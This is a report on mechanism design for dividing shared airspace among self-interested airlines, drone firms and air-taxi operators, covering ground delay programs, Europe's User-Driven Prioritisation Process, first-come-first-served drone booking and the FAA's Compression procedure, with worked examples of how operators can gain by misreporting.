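# Mechanism design for allocating shared airspace among self-interested operators

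## Who shares the airspace and what each operator knows privately

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. It can be applied to shared airspace, where airlines, drone companies and air-taxi fleets compete for the same routes, landing times and landing pads. This report uses "operator" to mean any self-interested company or person that flies one or more aircraft. Whoever divides up the airspace would like to know which flights are urgent and which could wait, but only the operators know that. An operator may gain by overstating a flight's urgency, so a rule for dividing airspace has to cope with reports that may be false.

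### Three settings

The oldest of these contests takes place at airports in bad weather. Low cloud or high wind cuts the number of aircraft that can land in an hour below the number scheduled. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then runs a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a controlled departure time, so that aircraft reach the destination at the rate it can accept. The FAA's *Ground Delay Program* gives the example of high winds at LaGuardia in New York, where flights due in a four-hour period wait 36 minutes on average and 74 at most. According to the FAA's *FAQ* on weather delay, weather caused 74 percent of system-impacting delays of more than 15 minutes between June 2017 and May 2023. The worst-hit airports also run close to capacity for much of the day, which leaves few quiet hours to move flights into. *Dynamic Auction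 Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a day at San Francisco, with 591 scheduled arrivals by 52 airlines. The airport normally takes 52 arrivals an hour. In the mild case it takes 39 an hour for four hours; in the severe case it takes none for two hours and then 26 an hour until three in the afternoon. Delay costs some flights more than others. In the paper's model, the cost of a minute's delay depends on the aircraft type's running cost per minute, and each further minute costs twice as much once the delay has used up the slack before the aircraft's next departure, because the next flight then leaves late too.

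Drones fly lower, in airspace that is still mostly empty. In two suburbs of Dallas–Fort Worth, however, the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing flew about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026, according to the Flytrex statement in sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). In one of the suburbs, a Wing facility operates 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. The companies' systems exchange flight intents (where and when each drone will fly) and adjust paths automatically when two drones would meet. Flytrex reports no conflicts. But a flight intent describes the path and not the value of the flight, so exchanging intents does not settle which of two deliveries would lose less by taking the detour. More operators may soon face that question. The federal rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of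 sight was still under review on 3 December 2026, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

*Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) models a network of vertiports, which are landing sites for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Each vertiport limits how many aircraft can arrive, depart and park at a given time. For each aircraft, the fleet operator submits a menu of options, made up of routes with set times and the option of staying parked, and bids on each one. When a vertiport is full, an aircraft can enter only if another leaves at the same time, so operators must exchange places with each other as well as compete for free ones. Such scarcity is mostly still in the future. Two companies have certificates that allow them to carry passengers, according to Planetizen's *Passengers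 in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026). Dubai plans to open its commercial service in the first half of 2027 with two aircraft, according to Christou's *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (2026).

### The common problem and five aims for a solution

After interviewing ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2022) stated the problem in general form in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*. Their formulation is for drones, but it fits the other two settings with small changes. Airspace has four dimensions, three of space and one of time, and a flight is a path through it. An allocation is feasible if no two paths intersect. The value of a flight is the amount of money that the operator's preferred route and time are worth to it, and the deviation cost is what the operator loses if the flight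 is delayed or rerouted. Both are private, and operators report whatever serves their own interests.

Seuken and colleagues illustrate how much these numbers can differ by contrasting a wedding photographer with a delivery company. The photographer wants a drone directly above the building when the couple walks out, and the flight loses most of its value if it is ten minutes late or a street away. The delivery company may not care which way its drone goes as long as the parcel arrives within the promised window. The photographer may also want a confirmed path well in advance, while a food delivery service learns of its next flight shortly before take-off. Some operators want just one of several possible flights, such as one on any of three mornings, and some would rather not disclose their plans until the last minute.

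An allocation rule must also respect limits that no bid can override. Police and emergency flights go first. Drones must keep a minimum distance from each other, which depends on the drone because some models cannot hover or turn on the spot. Seuken and colleagues treat a minimum level of safety as a fixed constraint and let a designer weigh additional safety against other goals only above that level.

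Within those limits, Seuken and colleagues name five aims: efficiency, fairness, simplicity, incentives and scalability. Efficiency means giving the airspace to the flights that gain most from it. First-come-first-served booking, which European Union rules of 2021 foresee, does not compare those gains. Everyone the researchers interviewed wanted the system to be fair, but the interviewees disagreed about what is fair. Some consider an auction fair because only the bids count, while others consider it unfair because operators differ so much in wealth. Simplicity means a low barrier to entry, for a hobby pilot as much as for a large fleet. The incentives should make truthful reporting the best choice for operators. Scalability matters because finding the best allocation for many flights can take impractically long, even if every operator's preferences are public. Seuken and colleagues state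 that no design can maximise all five aims at once.

### A corridor with three windows

Suppose a corridor has three successive time windows and can take one drone in each. A photographer, a delivery firm and a surveyor all want to use it, and each prefers the first window. Each operator reports the value of flying in the first window and the cost of each window of delay. The photographer reports 100 and 80, the delivery firm 12 and 2, and the surveyor 30 and 1.

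In the third window the photographer's flight would be worth 100 − 160 = −60. A sensible operator would not fly, so the flight counts as zero. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention and never lets the cost of a path exceed the value of the flight. The worth of each window, after deviation cost, is as follows.

| Operator | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
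|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Delivery firm | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Surveyor | 30 | 29 | 28 |

Each window is a slot, the right to use a runway, landing pad or piece of airspace in a stated time window. There are six ways to hand out the three slots. The best order is photographer, delivery firm, surveyor, which gives 100 + 10 + 28 = 138. Swapping the last two gives 137. The other four orders put the photographer second or third, and none of them gets above 60. The surveyor goes last despite having a higher value than the delivery firm, because its cost of waiting is 1 and the delivery firm's is 2.

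### Terms for judging an allocation

The sum just computed is welfare, meaning all operators' values minus their deviation costs. It excludes payments because they only move money from one party to another. Designers sometimes modify this sum. Su and colleagues give each operator a weight, so that a regulator can favour newcomers, and subtract a term for crowding at vertiports.

A mechanism is a rule that turns operators' reports into an allocation of airspace and, where used, payments. What an operator gets out of it is its utility, which Friedrich and colleagues define as

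utility = value − deviation cost − payment.

If the photographer flies in the second window and pays 5, its utility is 100 − 80 − 5 = 15. Each operator tries to maximize its own utility and does not care about welfare.

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no operator can do better without another doing worse. This is a much weaker requirement than maximum welfare. In the corridor, if no money changes hands, all six orders are Pareto efficient, even the worst, which has a welfare of 40, because everyone prefers an earlier window and nobody can move up without pushing someone else back. If operators can compensate each other, only the order with a welfare of 138 is Pareto efficient. For example, the order delivery firm, photographer, surveyor has a welfare of 60. If the first two swap, the photographer gains 80 and the delivery firm loses 2, so both are better off if the photographer pays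 the delivery firm any amount between 2 and 80.

That order may not be the fairest. Seuken and colleagues discuss measuring fairness by the utility of the worst-off operator. Without payments, the welfare-maximising order leaves the delivery firm with 10. Putting the delivery firm first, the photographer second and the surveyor third raises the minimum to 12, the highest any order can achieve, but reduces total welfare from 138 to 60. Another measure is envy-freeness, under which no operator prefers what another received. Without payments, no order in the corridor is envy-free, because two operators always miss the window that all three want.

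A mechanism is individually rational if no operator ends up worse off by taking part than it would have been by staying out. A drone operator without a booking gets nothing by staying out, so its utility must not fall below zero. An airline in a ground delay program already holds landing slots. The slots an operator holds when reallocation begins are its endowment, and Kim and colleagues compare each airline's result with what it would have kept without trading. A mechanism that pays airlines to give up slots also needs a source of money. It has budget balance if the payments it collects cover the payments it makes, so that it needs no outside money. A mechanism that collects 2 from the photographer and pays 5 to the delivery firm lacks budget balance, because the remaining 3 must come from outside.

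Operators can pay with credits instead of money. Credits are an artificial currency that operators can spend only inside the allocation system. An airline values them because they may buy it a better slot later.

### Truthful reports

Suppose the authority running the corridor picks the order with the highest reported welfare and charges nothing. The surveyor, who is due to fly last, reports a delay cost of 3 per window instead of the true 1. On these reports, putting the surveyor second and the delivery firm third yields 100 + 27 + 8 = 135, while the right order yields only 100 + 10 + 24 = 134. The surveyor moves up and gains 1, the delivery firm loses 2, and the authority believes it has found the best allocation. This lowers welfare by only 1, but the delivery firm could do far more harm by reporting a value of 200 and a delay cost of 100 to get the first window. It would gain 2, and welfare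 would fall from 138 to 60.

A mechanism is strategyproof if reporting truthfully is best for each operator whatever the others report. This is practical because an operator can decide what to report without considering its competitors. A weaker property is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which means that reporting truthfully is best on average when the others also report truthfully. The average is over the values the others might have, so an operator needs some idea of how likely those values are, and it may regret reporting truthfully once it learns the actual ones. Seuken and colleagues warn that even this weaker property is often impossible to achieve when flights keep arriving and plans keep changing.

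The best-known way to get truthful reports is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each operator the total welfare the others lose because of its presence. In general, it works only if the allocation is the best one given the reports, and for large fleets that allocation may take too long to compute. Friedrich and colleagues therefore turn to maximal-in-range rules, which choose the best outcome from a set that the reports cannot change. For example, an authority could pick two of the corridor's six orders before seeing any reports, then choose whichever of the two has the higher reported welfare.

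### The revelation principle

Many real rules do not reward truthful reports. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, an operator that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so everyone bids less than that. The revelation principle is why a designer can still consider only truthful mechanisms without losing anything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), credits the first version to Gibbard in 1973, and its extension to behaviour that is best on average to several researchers working independently, among them Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and Myerson, all in 1979.

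Suppose the operators in any given mechanism have settled into strategies that are each best given what the others do. Now place an agent between each operator and the mechanism. The operator tells the agent its value and deviation cost, and the agent plays the strategy that an operator with those numbers would have played. Lying would only make the agent play a different strategy, which the operator could have played itself under the old mechanism but had no reason to. So the operator does at least as well by telling the truth. Together, the agents and the old mechanism form a new mechanism with the same allocations and payments, in which operators do best by reporting their private information truthfully. Economists call a mechanism direct if operators simply report their private information to it.

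The sealed-bid auction illustrates the conversion. Suppose two operators want the same window, and each one's value for it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If one always bids half its value, the other, with value *v* and bid *b*, wins with probability *b*/50 and gains *v* − *b* when it wins. Its expected gain is largest at *b* = *v*/2, so bidding half is the best reply to bidding half. In the direct version, the operators report their values, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half its report. Reporting truthfully is now best on average, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, but it is not strategyproof. An operator with a value of 100 that learned its rival had reported 10 would report 11 and pay 5.50 instead of 50.

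The principle is most useful for ruling things out. If no truthful direct mechanism can combine, say, maximum welfare with budget balance and individual rationality in some setting, then no other mechanism can. It is less useful for guaranteeing a good outcome. The Academy points out that a mechanism may have several equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, and a good outcome in one does not rule out a poor outcome in another. A direct mechanism can also require operators to report too much. In open airspace each operator would have to report its preferences over every possible flight path, which Seuken and colleagues consider obviously impractical. Two numbers are enough in the corridor only because flights there can deviate only by being delayed, and each window of delay reduces a flight's value to its operator by the same amount.

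## Deciding what operators should report

A complete report of an operator's preferences would be enormous even for a small piece of open airspace. In a single layer divided into a grid of ten by ten cells, a drone flying from one corner to the opposite one has 48,620 possible routes if every move takes it one cell closer. If it can also pause for up to five time steps in total on the way, there are about 1.6 billion possible flights, and the operator would have to value each one.

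With landing slots, the problem is instead that an airline may not know its costs or want to share them. A computer could easily handle the 1,800 numbers needed to describe the costs of an airline with 30 flights and 60 available slots. Gurtner and Bolić (2023), in *Impact of cost approximation on the efficiency of collaborative regulation resolution mechanisms*, write that some airlines have detailed cost models that learn from past disruptions, while others go by punctuality or the number of missed connections. Airlines told the researchers that they might send a few parameters for each flight but would not be comfortable giving much detail about their costs.

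### Shorter forms of report

The shortest useful report is a single preferred path, which the authority approves or rejects. The operator does all the route planning and replans after a rejection. The authority learns nothing about the operator's second choice, so, as Seuken and colleagues point out, it cannot make any trade-offs. In the corridor, all three operators would ask for the first window. If the authority fills the windows in order of filing, and the surveyor files first, the delivery firm second and the photographer last, welfare is 40 instead of 138.

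An airline with several delayed flights can rank them by urgency. The airline still plans the routes, and the authority only assigns times. The ranking doesn't show how much each flight is worth to the airline in money, so the authority can't use it to choose between two airlines that have each marked a flight as their most urgent.

Operators can report a value for the flight and a cost per time step, as in the path-finding mechanism of Friedrich and colleagues, and leave route planning to the authority's software. This suits a hobby pilot, who needs to supply only a start, a destination and two numbers. But this format assumes that a minute of hovering costs as much as a minute's detour, and that the tenth minute of delay costs no more than the first.

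A menu of routes with a bid on each, as in the vertiport auction of Su and colleagues, has neither limitation. The operator plans every route on the menu and the authority picks one, but the authority cannot pick a route that the operator did not list. If the delivery firm and the surveyor both bid only on the first two windows of the corridor, the third stays empty, the delivery firm does not fly, and welfare drops from 138 to 129.

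Chakrabarti and Dixit propose that operators report weights on travel time, control effort (roughly, how hard the aircraft has to manoeuvre) and position, which central software uses to work out the paths. The photographer could then put a heavy weight on position, which isn't possible when operators report a cost per time step. But operators still have no obvious way to express a deadline in a weighted sum.

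An authority may have to give up optimising the allocation to get more information from operators, and this is not always worthwhile. Amy Kim's dissertation, *Collaborative Resource Allocation Strategies for Air Traffic Flow Management*, examines a US programme that delays flights on the ground when airspace along their route is congested, extended to include rerouting. In her model, traffic managers can estimate part of each flight's cost, but only the operator knows its remaining route preferences. One scheme asks operators for those preferences and serves operators in the order they submit them. Another computes the best allocation from the managers' estimates alone. In her numerical examples, each scheme sometimes costs operators less than the other. Kim also shows that if managers asked for the preferences and then optimised over them, operators would have an incentive to overstate them.

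### Europe's User-Driven Prioritisation Process

Europe has built a procedure around airlines' rankings of their own flights, called the User-Driven Prioritisation Process (UDPP). It has been under development since 2012, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership behind the European Union's air traffic research. By 2023, one set of its tools was in use at eight airports, including Paris Charles de Gaulle, Frankfurt and Munich. The fuller version in EUROCONTROL's *SESAR Solution 39 OSED-SPR-INTEROP for V3* (2023) applies when an airport cannot take all the flights due to arrive.

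1. The airport or the local traffic managers detect the shortage and ask the Network Manager, which coordinates traffic flow across Europe, to open a UDPP measure.
2. The Network Manager's software gives every flight a baseline slot. It goes through the flights in order of planned arrival and gives each the first free slot. This rule, known as first planned, first served, minimises the total minutes of delay but ignores what the minutes cost.
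3. The Network Manager publishes the baseline, and each airline sees how late its flights will be.
4. Airlines try out priorities in a what-if tool, which shows them the resulting times without publishing anything.
5. An airline that likes a result submits its priorities. The software recalculates the slots and publishes them. Airlines can resubmit as often as they wish.
6. Each flight has a cut-off time before departure, which leaves the departure airport time to change its sequence and the arrival airport a further period, provisionally 30 minutes, to organise arrivals. After the cut-off, the last submitted priority stands. A flight whose airline submitted nothing keeps its baseline slot.
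7. The arrival airport can still adjust the sequence, in coordination with the Network Manager.

Priorities run from 1, the most urgent, to 999. The software takes an airline's flights in order of priority and assigns each flight the earliest of the airline's own slots that the flight can use, so other airlines' flights don't move. In an example from EUROCONTROL, an airline has flights 2, 4, 5 and 8 in the slots with the same numbers, and it ranks them 8, 4, 5, 2. Flight 8 cannot arrive early enough for slot 2, so it takes slot 4. Flight 4 moves up to slot 2, flight 5 keeps slot 5, and flight 2 drops back to slot 8.

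An airline with no slot of its own near the time a flight needs can protect that flight by giving up an earlier slot. Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*, describe an airline with slots at 10:02, 10:14 and 10:18. The flight in the 10:14 slot was due at 10:07, and the airline wants it on time. The airline gives up the 10:02 slot and receives the 10:08 slot for this flight. Three flights of other airlines each move up two minutes to fill the gap. The airline's last flight moves up to 10:14, and the flight that would have landed at 10:02 now lands at 10:18.

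A third tool, the margin, lets an airline state the latest acceptable time for a flight, and the software tries to meet that time using the airline's own slots. This helps dispatchers who know when a delay becomes serious but could not estimate its cost.

EUROCONTROL's governing principle is that one airline's priorities must not delay another airline's flights beyond their baseline. Protecting a flight can violate this principle in rare cases, when no other flight can arrive early enough to use the slot the airline gave up. Gasparin and colleagues simulated 1,000 capacity shortages at 25 large European airports and found that protection caused such delays in 49 of them, averaging four minutes per affected flight. The delays disappeared when they let flights land up to five minutes ahead of schedule.

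A ranking is a good form of report because an airline can work out the best order for its flights privately, with whatever cost information it has, and send only the result. Exaggeration gains it nothing, since calling every flight urgent does not produce extra slots. The drawback is that airlines cannot trade with each other beyond the limited exchanges that protection brings about. In the simulations, UDPP cut total delay costs by 34 percent relative to the baseline. A central optimiser that had every airline's cost data and could move any flight cut them by 61.5 percent, or by about 57 percent when it had to leave every airline at least as well off as under the baseline. Airlines with three or fewer flights in a shortage gained almost nothing from UDPP. They made up 83 percent of the airlines involved and bore a quarter of the baseline costs.

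### The shape of delay costs

An airline's delay cost, the part of its deviation cost that comes from lateness, tends to rise gradually and then jump. EUROCONTROL lists three typical causes of a jump: the crew reaches its limit on working hours, many passengers miss a connection, or the aircraft runs into an airport's night curfew. Missed connections are expensive partly because European Union rules can require the airline to provide meals, accommodation, another flight and compensation. One of the cost curves in Gurtner and Bolić jumps at 75 minutes of delay and again at about 160. A half-hour delay can therefore cost far more on one flight than on another.

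The jump may also come hours later and somewhere else. A morning delay can carry through several of an aircraft's later flights and cause it to miss an evening curfew. In simulations by Gasparin and colleagues, the baseline allocation led to 3,957 curfew violations and 308,694 missed connections. When airlines used UDPP, curfew violations fell by 42 percent and missed connections by 34 percent.

Airlines keep their costs confidential, so researchers reconstruct the curves from schedules, passenger itineraries and published reference values. Both simulations use passenger itineraries from September 2014. The jumps almost certainly exist, but their size and timing in the simulations are estimates.

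### What a simplified cost curve loses

Gurtner and Bolić measured what happens when airlines send a simplified curve instead of the full one. They simulated a day of European traffic 1,000 times for each of 21 airports. Whenever an airport restricted arrivals, they recorded the slots, the flights and each flight's full cost curve. They then fitted simple shapes to the curves. The best compromise had three main parameters: a steady slope, the delay at which the cost jumps, and the size of the jump. Even this shape fitted the full curves only moderately well.

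Next, they ran each allocation rule on both versions of the curves and calculated the resulting costs from the full curves. The savings below are relative to first planned, first served.

| Rule | Full curves | Simplified curves |
|---|---|---|
| UDPP, each airline optimising its own flights | about 45% | about 35% |
| Central optimiser, moving any flight | about 58% | about 48% |

Simplification reduces savings by about ten percentage points under either rule. The shape of the simplified curve matters a great deal. When it had a jump but no slope, the central optimiser saved only between a quarter and a third of what it saved with full curves.

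Gurtner and Bolić draw a pessimistic conclusion from the diagonal of the table. Airlines that know their costs can use the full curves in UDPP, because the curves never leave the company, while a central optimiser would probably have to use simplified ones. The relevant comparison is therefore 45 percent for UDPP against 48 percent for the central optimiser, and the 48 percent figure assumes that airlines report honestly even though the optimiser rewards exaggeration. These numbers seem to give little reason to build a central exchange.

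The later simulations by Gasparin and colleagues, including Gurtner and Bolić, leave much more room to improve on UDPP. The gap between UDPP and the central optimiser is 27 points, or 40 if each shortage counts equally regardless of its total cost. Even if simplification took ten points off the optimiser's savings there too, the optimiser would still be well ahead of UDPP. The pessimistic conclusion may therefore depend on the traffic and costs in the 2023 simulation.

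Simplifying the curves also unexpectedly made the results less sensitive to errors in them. Gurtner and Bolić added random errors to represent airlines that misjudge their own costs. With the largest errors, the central optimiser did 8 percent worse than first planned, first served when it used the full curves, but still saved 38 percent when it used simplified versions of the same faulty curves. Gurtner and Bolić do not know why. Fitting a simple shape may average out errors that go in both directions while keeping the main jump. If so, it would help less when an airline consistently underestimates its costs, and nobody outside the airlines knows what kinds of errors they make.

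### How a simple form undermines truthfulness

The simple form can lose information even when operators report honestly, and it can also remove their reason to be honest. Suppose a courier wants to use the corridor to get a parcel to a train that leaves soon after the second window. Its flight is worth 50 in the first window, 48 in the second and 5 in the third. The form takes only a value and a constant cost per window, so the courier cannot report these values accurately. A cost of 2 gives 50, 48 and 46, which overstates the third window, and a cost of 22.5 gives 50, 27.5 and 5, which understates the second.

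The authority chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare and charges VCG payments, which would normally make truthful reporting the best choice. Each rival has values of 30, 20 and 10, which fit the form, and reports them truthfully. The courier's utility depends on how many rivals there are.

| Courier's report | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 48, 46 | Window 2, pays 0, utility 48 | Window 3, pays 0, utility 5 |
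| 50, 27.5, 5 | Window 1, pays 10, utility 40 | Window 1, pays 20, utility 30 |
| 50, 48, 5 (not possible on this form) | Window 2, pays 0, utility 48 | Window 2, pays 10, utility 38 |

Against one rival, the courier should report the low cost, because the rival then takes the first window and the courier gets the second for free. Against two rivals, the same report puts the courier in the third window, because the authority believes that it hardly minds flying last. The high cost is now better, although it puts the courier in the first window at a price of 20 when it would rather have the second for 10. Reporting a cost in between doesn't help, because with two rivals any cost below 10 puts the courier in the third window and any cost above 10 puts it in the first.

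The courier therefore has to guess whether there will be a second rival. If it must choose between these two reports, the low cost is better on average only when the chance of a second rival is below 8/33, or about 24 percent. The guess also affects the other operators. With two rivals, welfare would be 88 if the courier reported its true values, but it is 80 with the high-cost report and 55 with the low-cost report.

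### Richer forms, questions and software

The most direct remedy is to add a line to the form for a sudden extra loss. If the courier can report a value of 50, a cost of 2 per window and an extra loss of 41 after the second window, it can express its values exactly, and truthful reporting is again its best choice. The same line works for any operator whose costs rise steadily apart from a single jump. Airlines' costs are less regular. Gurtner and Bolić found that adding a second jump barely improved the fit to their airline cost curves, so a slightly longer form would still leave many airlines unable to report their true costs.

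A menu would let the courier bid 50, 48 and 5 directly. This solves the problem in the corridor, where there are only three windows to list. In a larger airspace, the operator has to choose a few routes to put on the menu, and the best choice depends on which routes its rivals are likely to leave free, so the operator still has to guess what they will do.

The authority can also ask questions one at a time and stop when it knows enough. In the original corridor, it might first ask the photographer, the delivery firm and the surveyor what the first window is worth to them. They answer 100, 12 and 30. It then asks the photographer about the second window, and the answer is 20. Since nobody prefers a later window, any order that does not put the photographer first is worth at most 20 + 12 + 30 = 62, while putting the photographer first is worth at least 100. The authority then asks the other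 two what they would lose by moving from the second window to the third. The delivery firm would lose 2 and the surveyor 1, so the surveyor goes last. The authority needed only six answers, rather than all nine values in the full table.

Questioning also has drawbacks. An operator can infer from the questions how the allocation is going and adjust its later answers. Payments may require more questions. To charge the photographer for its effect on the other two, for example, the authority would also have to ask what each of them loses by moving from the first window to the second. Time for questions is also short, since European airlines typically learn their slots about three hours before departure. UDPP's what-if tool lets the airline query the system instead, and the airline reveals nothing until it submits.

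Software could do the reporting. Seuken and colleagues recommend tools that help operators report the most important parts of their preferences and hide the market's complexity. Gasparin and colleagues built such a tool for UDPP. It takes an airline's cost curves and baseline slots and finds the priorities and protections that minimise the airline's own cost. It took 0.3 seconds on average and 17.7 seconds for an airline with 198 flights. The airline runs it on its own computers, so its costs remain private.

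The tool relies on the airline having accurate cost curves. Gasparin and colleagues note that airlines hold the necessary data, but dispatchers can't always get it in time. The tool also leaves out what other airlines will do, because an airline cannot know their priorities in advance. This matters little in UDPP, where rivals can affect an airline's slots only through protection, but it would matter a great deal to the courier. Software filling in the two-number form for the courier would need to forecast how many rivals will turn up, and if the forecast was wrong, the courier could still miss the train.

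## Checking how existing booking and rationing rules are gamed

An authority can avoid false cost reports by not using costs at all. Today's rules for drone bookings and for landing slots in bad weather mostly do this. But operators can still gain by booking early, keeping slots they don't need, or misstating when a flight can land.

### First come, first served for drones

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) governs drone traffic in U-space, the zones where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. Before each flight, the operator sends a request to a certified service provider, which accepts it if the path does not cross any authorised flight in space and time. Special operations such as police and rescue flights have priority. Under Article 10, requests of equal priority "shall be processed on a first come first served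 basis". The article sets no charge for an authorisation, no penalty for leaving one unused and no limit on how early an operator may apply. The consolidated text of February 2026 keeps the first-come, first-served rule unchanged.

The queue has had little use so far. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* counts only one U-space area in the European Union, and a limited one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed letting member states drop advance deconfliction where there is little drone traffic, Unmanned Airspace reports. Drones would then keep clear of each other in flight, probably with devices like those FLARM sells. According to FLARM, the lighter regime would not apply in urban areas, so cities, where operators are most likely to want the same paths, would keep the queue.

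The US rule still under review has a statutory deadline of 7 December 2026, according to Ryan. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that the 2025 proposal leaves the separation of planned flights to private data service providers and lets an operator act as its own provider. The queue comes from the software these providers share, which currently accepts flights first come, first served, according to Jessen (2025) in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*. The proposal also ties priority to equipment. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except in areas such as those around airports. The FAA reopened comments on that part in January 2026.

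Operators can't game first come, first served by misreporting costs, because they don't report any. If the filing order is fixed, the rule is also strategyproof, meaning that an operator always does best by requesting its favourite among the paths still free. It can have any path that earlier filers have left, and its request cannot change what they took.

Truthful filing does not guarantee high welfare. If the surveyor files first, then the delivery firm, then the photographer, the result is still only 40 in the corridor, although nobody has lied. But a wedding photographer knows the date months ahead and would normally file first, in which case welfare is at least 137.

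But operators choose when to file, and a free booking is worth having even for a flight that will probably not happen. Suppose the delivery firm has a one-in-ten chance of receiving an order for that afternoon. If it waits until it knows, the photographer and the surveyor will have taken the first two windows. The firm then gets the third window, worth 8, one time in ten, an average of 0.80. If it books the first window in advance and lets the booking lapse when no order comes, it gets 12 one time in ten, an average of 1.20. Booking early gains the firm 0.40, but it pushes the photographer into the second window, at a loss of 80, and the surveyor into the third, at a loss of 1. Expected welfare falls from 129.80 to 49.20. The firm could also book the second window in case the order comes late, and then the photographer would not fly at all.

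When many operators file at once, the speed of their connections matters too. Jessen simulated a city with 40 planned flights, divided between two service providers. A new airspace restriction, such as one for a VIP visit, forces all 40 to replan at about the same time. Each provider checks a new plan against a shared record of accepted flights. If another flight enters the record before the check is finished, the provider must start again, up to five times. An operator can therefore file first and still lose to one whose provider finishes its check sooner.

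Jessen followed one flight that was always rejected when both providers had equally good connections. As he slowed the other provider's connection, the flight's chance of acceptance rose. A provider could gain the same advantage by moving its computers closer to the shared record, or by attacking a rival's network. The repeated checks also took time. When 40 plans were filed within 30 seconds, a check could take nearly 30 seconds, half the minute a drone already in the air had to get a new plan accepted. These results come from a single scenario, and the simulated providers did not try to reroute or negotiate.

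The authority can end the race by deciding requests together at a set time before take-off. The *QWIRTTA final technical report* traces this idea to the European concept of operations for U-space. Carraminana, Besada and colleagues (2024) propose a similar delay, during which operators see the probability that their request will succeed. An operator that files a week early then has no advantage over one that files an hour before the deadline. The authority still needs another way to choose between conflicting requests, and operators can ask for more than they need unless it charges for unused bookings.

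### Ration-by-schedule and Compression

Under ration-by-schedule, the FAA assigns landing slots in the order of the published schedule, which airlines cannot change on the day. When a ground delay program cuts an airport from 60 landings an hour to 30, the FAA replaces the 60 one-minute slots with 30 two-minute slots. The tenth flight in the original schedule gets the tenth new slot.

Before it adopted ration-by-schedule, the FAA ranked flights by when airlines said they could depart. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) describes how this discouraged honest reporting. If an airline reported a mechanical problem, its flight dropped in the ranking and got a weather delay on top of the mechanical one, so airlines did not report such problems. Under ration-by-schedule, reporting a problem no longer affects the flight's place in the ranking.

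Airlines cancel some flights after they learn their new slots, for example because a crew would exceed its legal working hours. An airline may move another of its own flights into the empty slot, but often it has none that can arrive early enough to use it. Since 1998 the FAA has filled these slots with a procedure called Compression, which it typically runs once an hour.

1. The software takes the earliest vacant slot.
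2. If the slot's owner has a later flight that can use it, the software moves up the earliest such flight.
3. Otherwise, it moves up the earliest later flight of any airline that can use the slot.
4. The owner of the vacant slot receives the slot that this flight has left. The software then tries to fill that slot in the same way, and when no flight can use it, goes on to the next vacant slot.

Schummer and Vohra give an example with five slots and three airlines. Airline A has cancelled its flight in slot 1, and airline B has cancelled its flight in slot 2. Each airline has one flight left.

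| Airline | Slots owned | Flight starts in | Earliest slot it can use | After Compression | If A and B trade alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A's flight cannot use slot 1, so C's flight moves there from slot 3. A receives slot 3 in return and moves its flight there. B's flight then moves up into B's other slot. Every airline gains, and A does so by giving up a slot it could not use.

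### Which lies pay under Compression

Schummer and Vohra prove that airlines cannot gain from misreporting when their flights can arrive. In their proof, they consider the first moment when a false report changes which flight moves. There are two cases, and at least one flight is worse off in each. If the airline has denied that a flight can use a slot it could use, the flight ends up later than it would have with an honest report. If the airline has claimed a slot that the flight cannot reach, the flight ends up with a slot it cannot use.

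This is a limited kind of truthfulness, because Schummer and Vohra count an airline as better off only if some of its flights land earlier and none lands later. Their proof doesn't cover an airline that would accept ten minutes' delay on a half-empty flight to save ten minutes on a full one.

Even the limited result depends on when airlines rearrange their own flights, as Schummer and Abizada show in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (2012, revised 2017). Suppose slot 1 is vacant and its owner has no flight to put there. Airline A has a minor flight in slot 2 that cannot land earlier, and an urgent flight in slot 4. Airline B has a flight in slot 3. Both B's flight and A's urgent flight could use slot 1.

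If A reports honestly, compression moves B's flight to slot 1 and A's urgent flight to slot 3. A then swaps its own two flights, so the urgent one lands in slot 2 and the minor one in slot 3. If A instead falsely claims that the minor flight could use slot 1, compression moves that flight to slot 1, B's flight to slot 2 and A's urgent flight to slot 3. A again swaps its two flights, so the urgent one lands in slot 1 and the minor one in slot 3. Compared with honest reporting, A's urgent flight lands one slot earlier, B's flight lands one slot later, and A's minor flight lands in the same slot.

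A doesn't need to lie if it puts its flights in the best order before Compression runs. The urgent flight then starts in slot 2, ahead of B's, and moves to slot 1 with honest reports. Schummer and Abizada prove that the limited result holds in general when airlines reorder their own flights first.

An airline can also game the rules by keeping a cancelled flight on the list and claiming that it will land in its present slot, so that nobody else can use the slot. US transport officials worried about this as early as 1996. Schummer and Vohra give an example in which an airline benefits from doing this. Airline A owns vacant slots 1 and 3 and has one flight, in slot 6, that can land in slot 4 or later. Airline B owns vacant slot 2 and has flights in slots 5 and 7, and airline C has a flight in slot 4.

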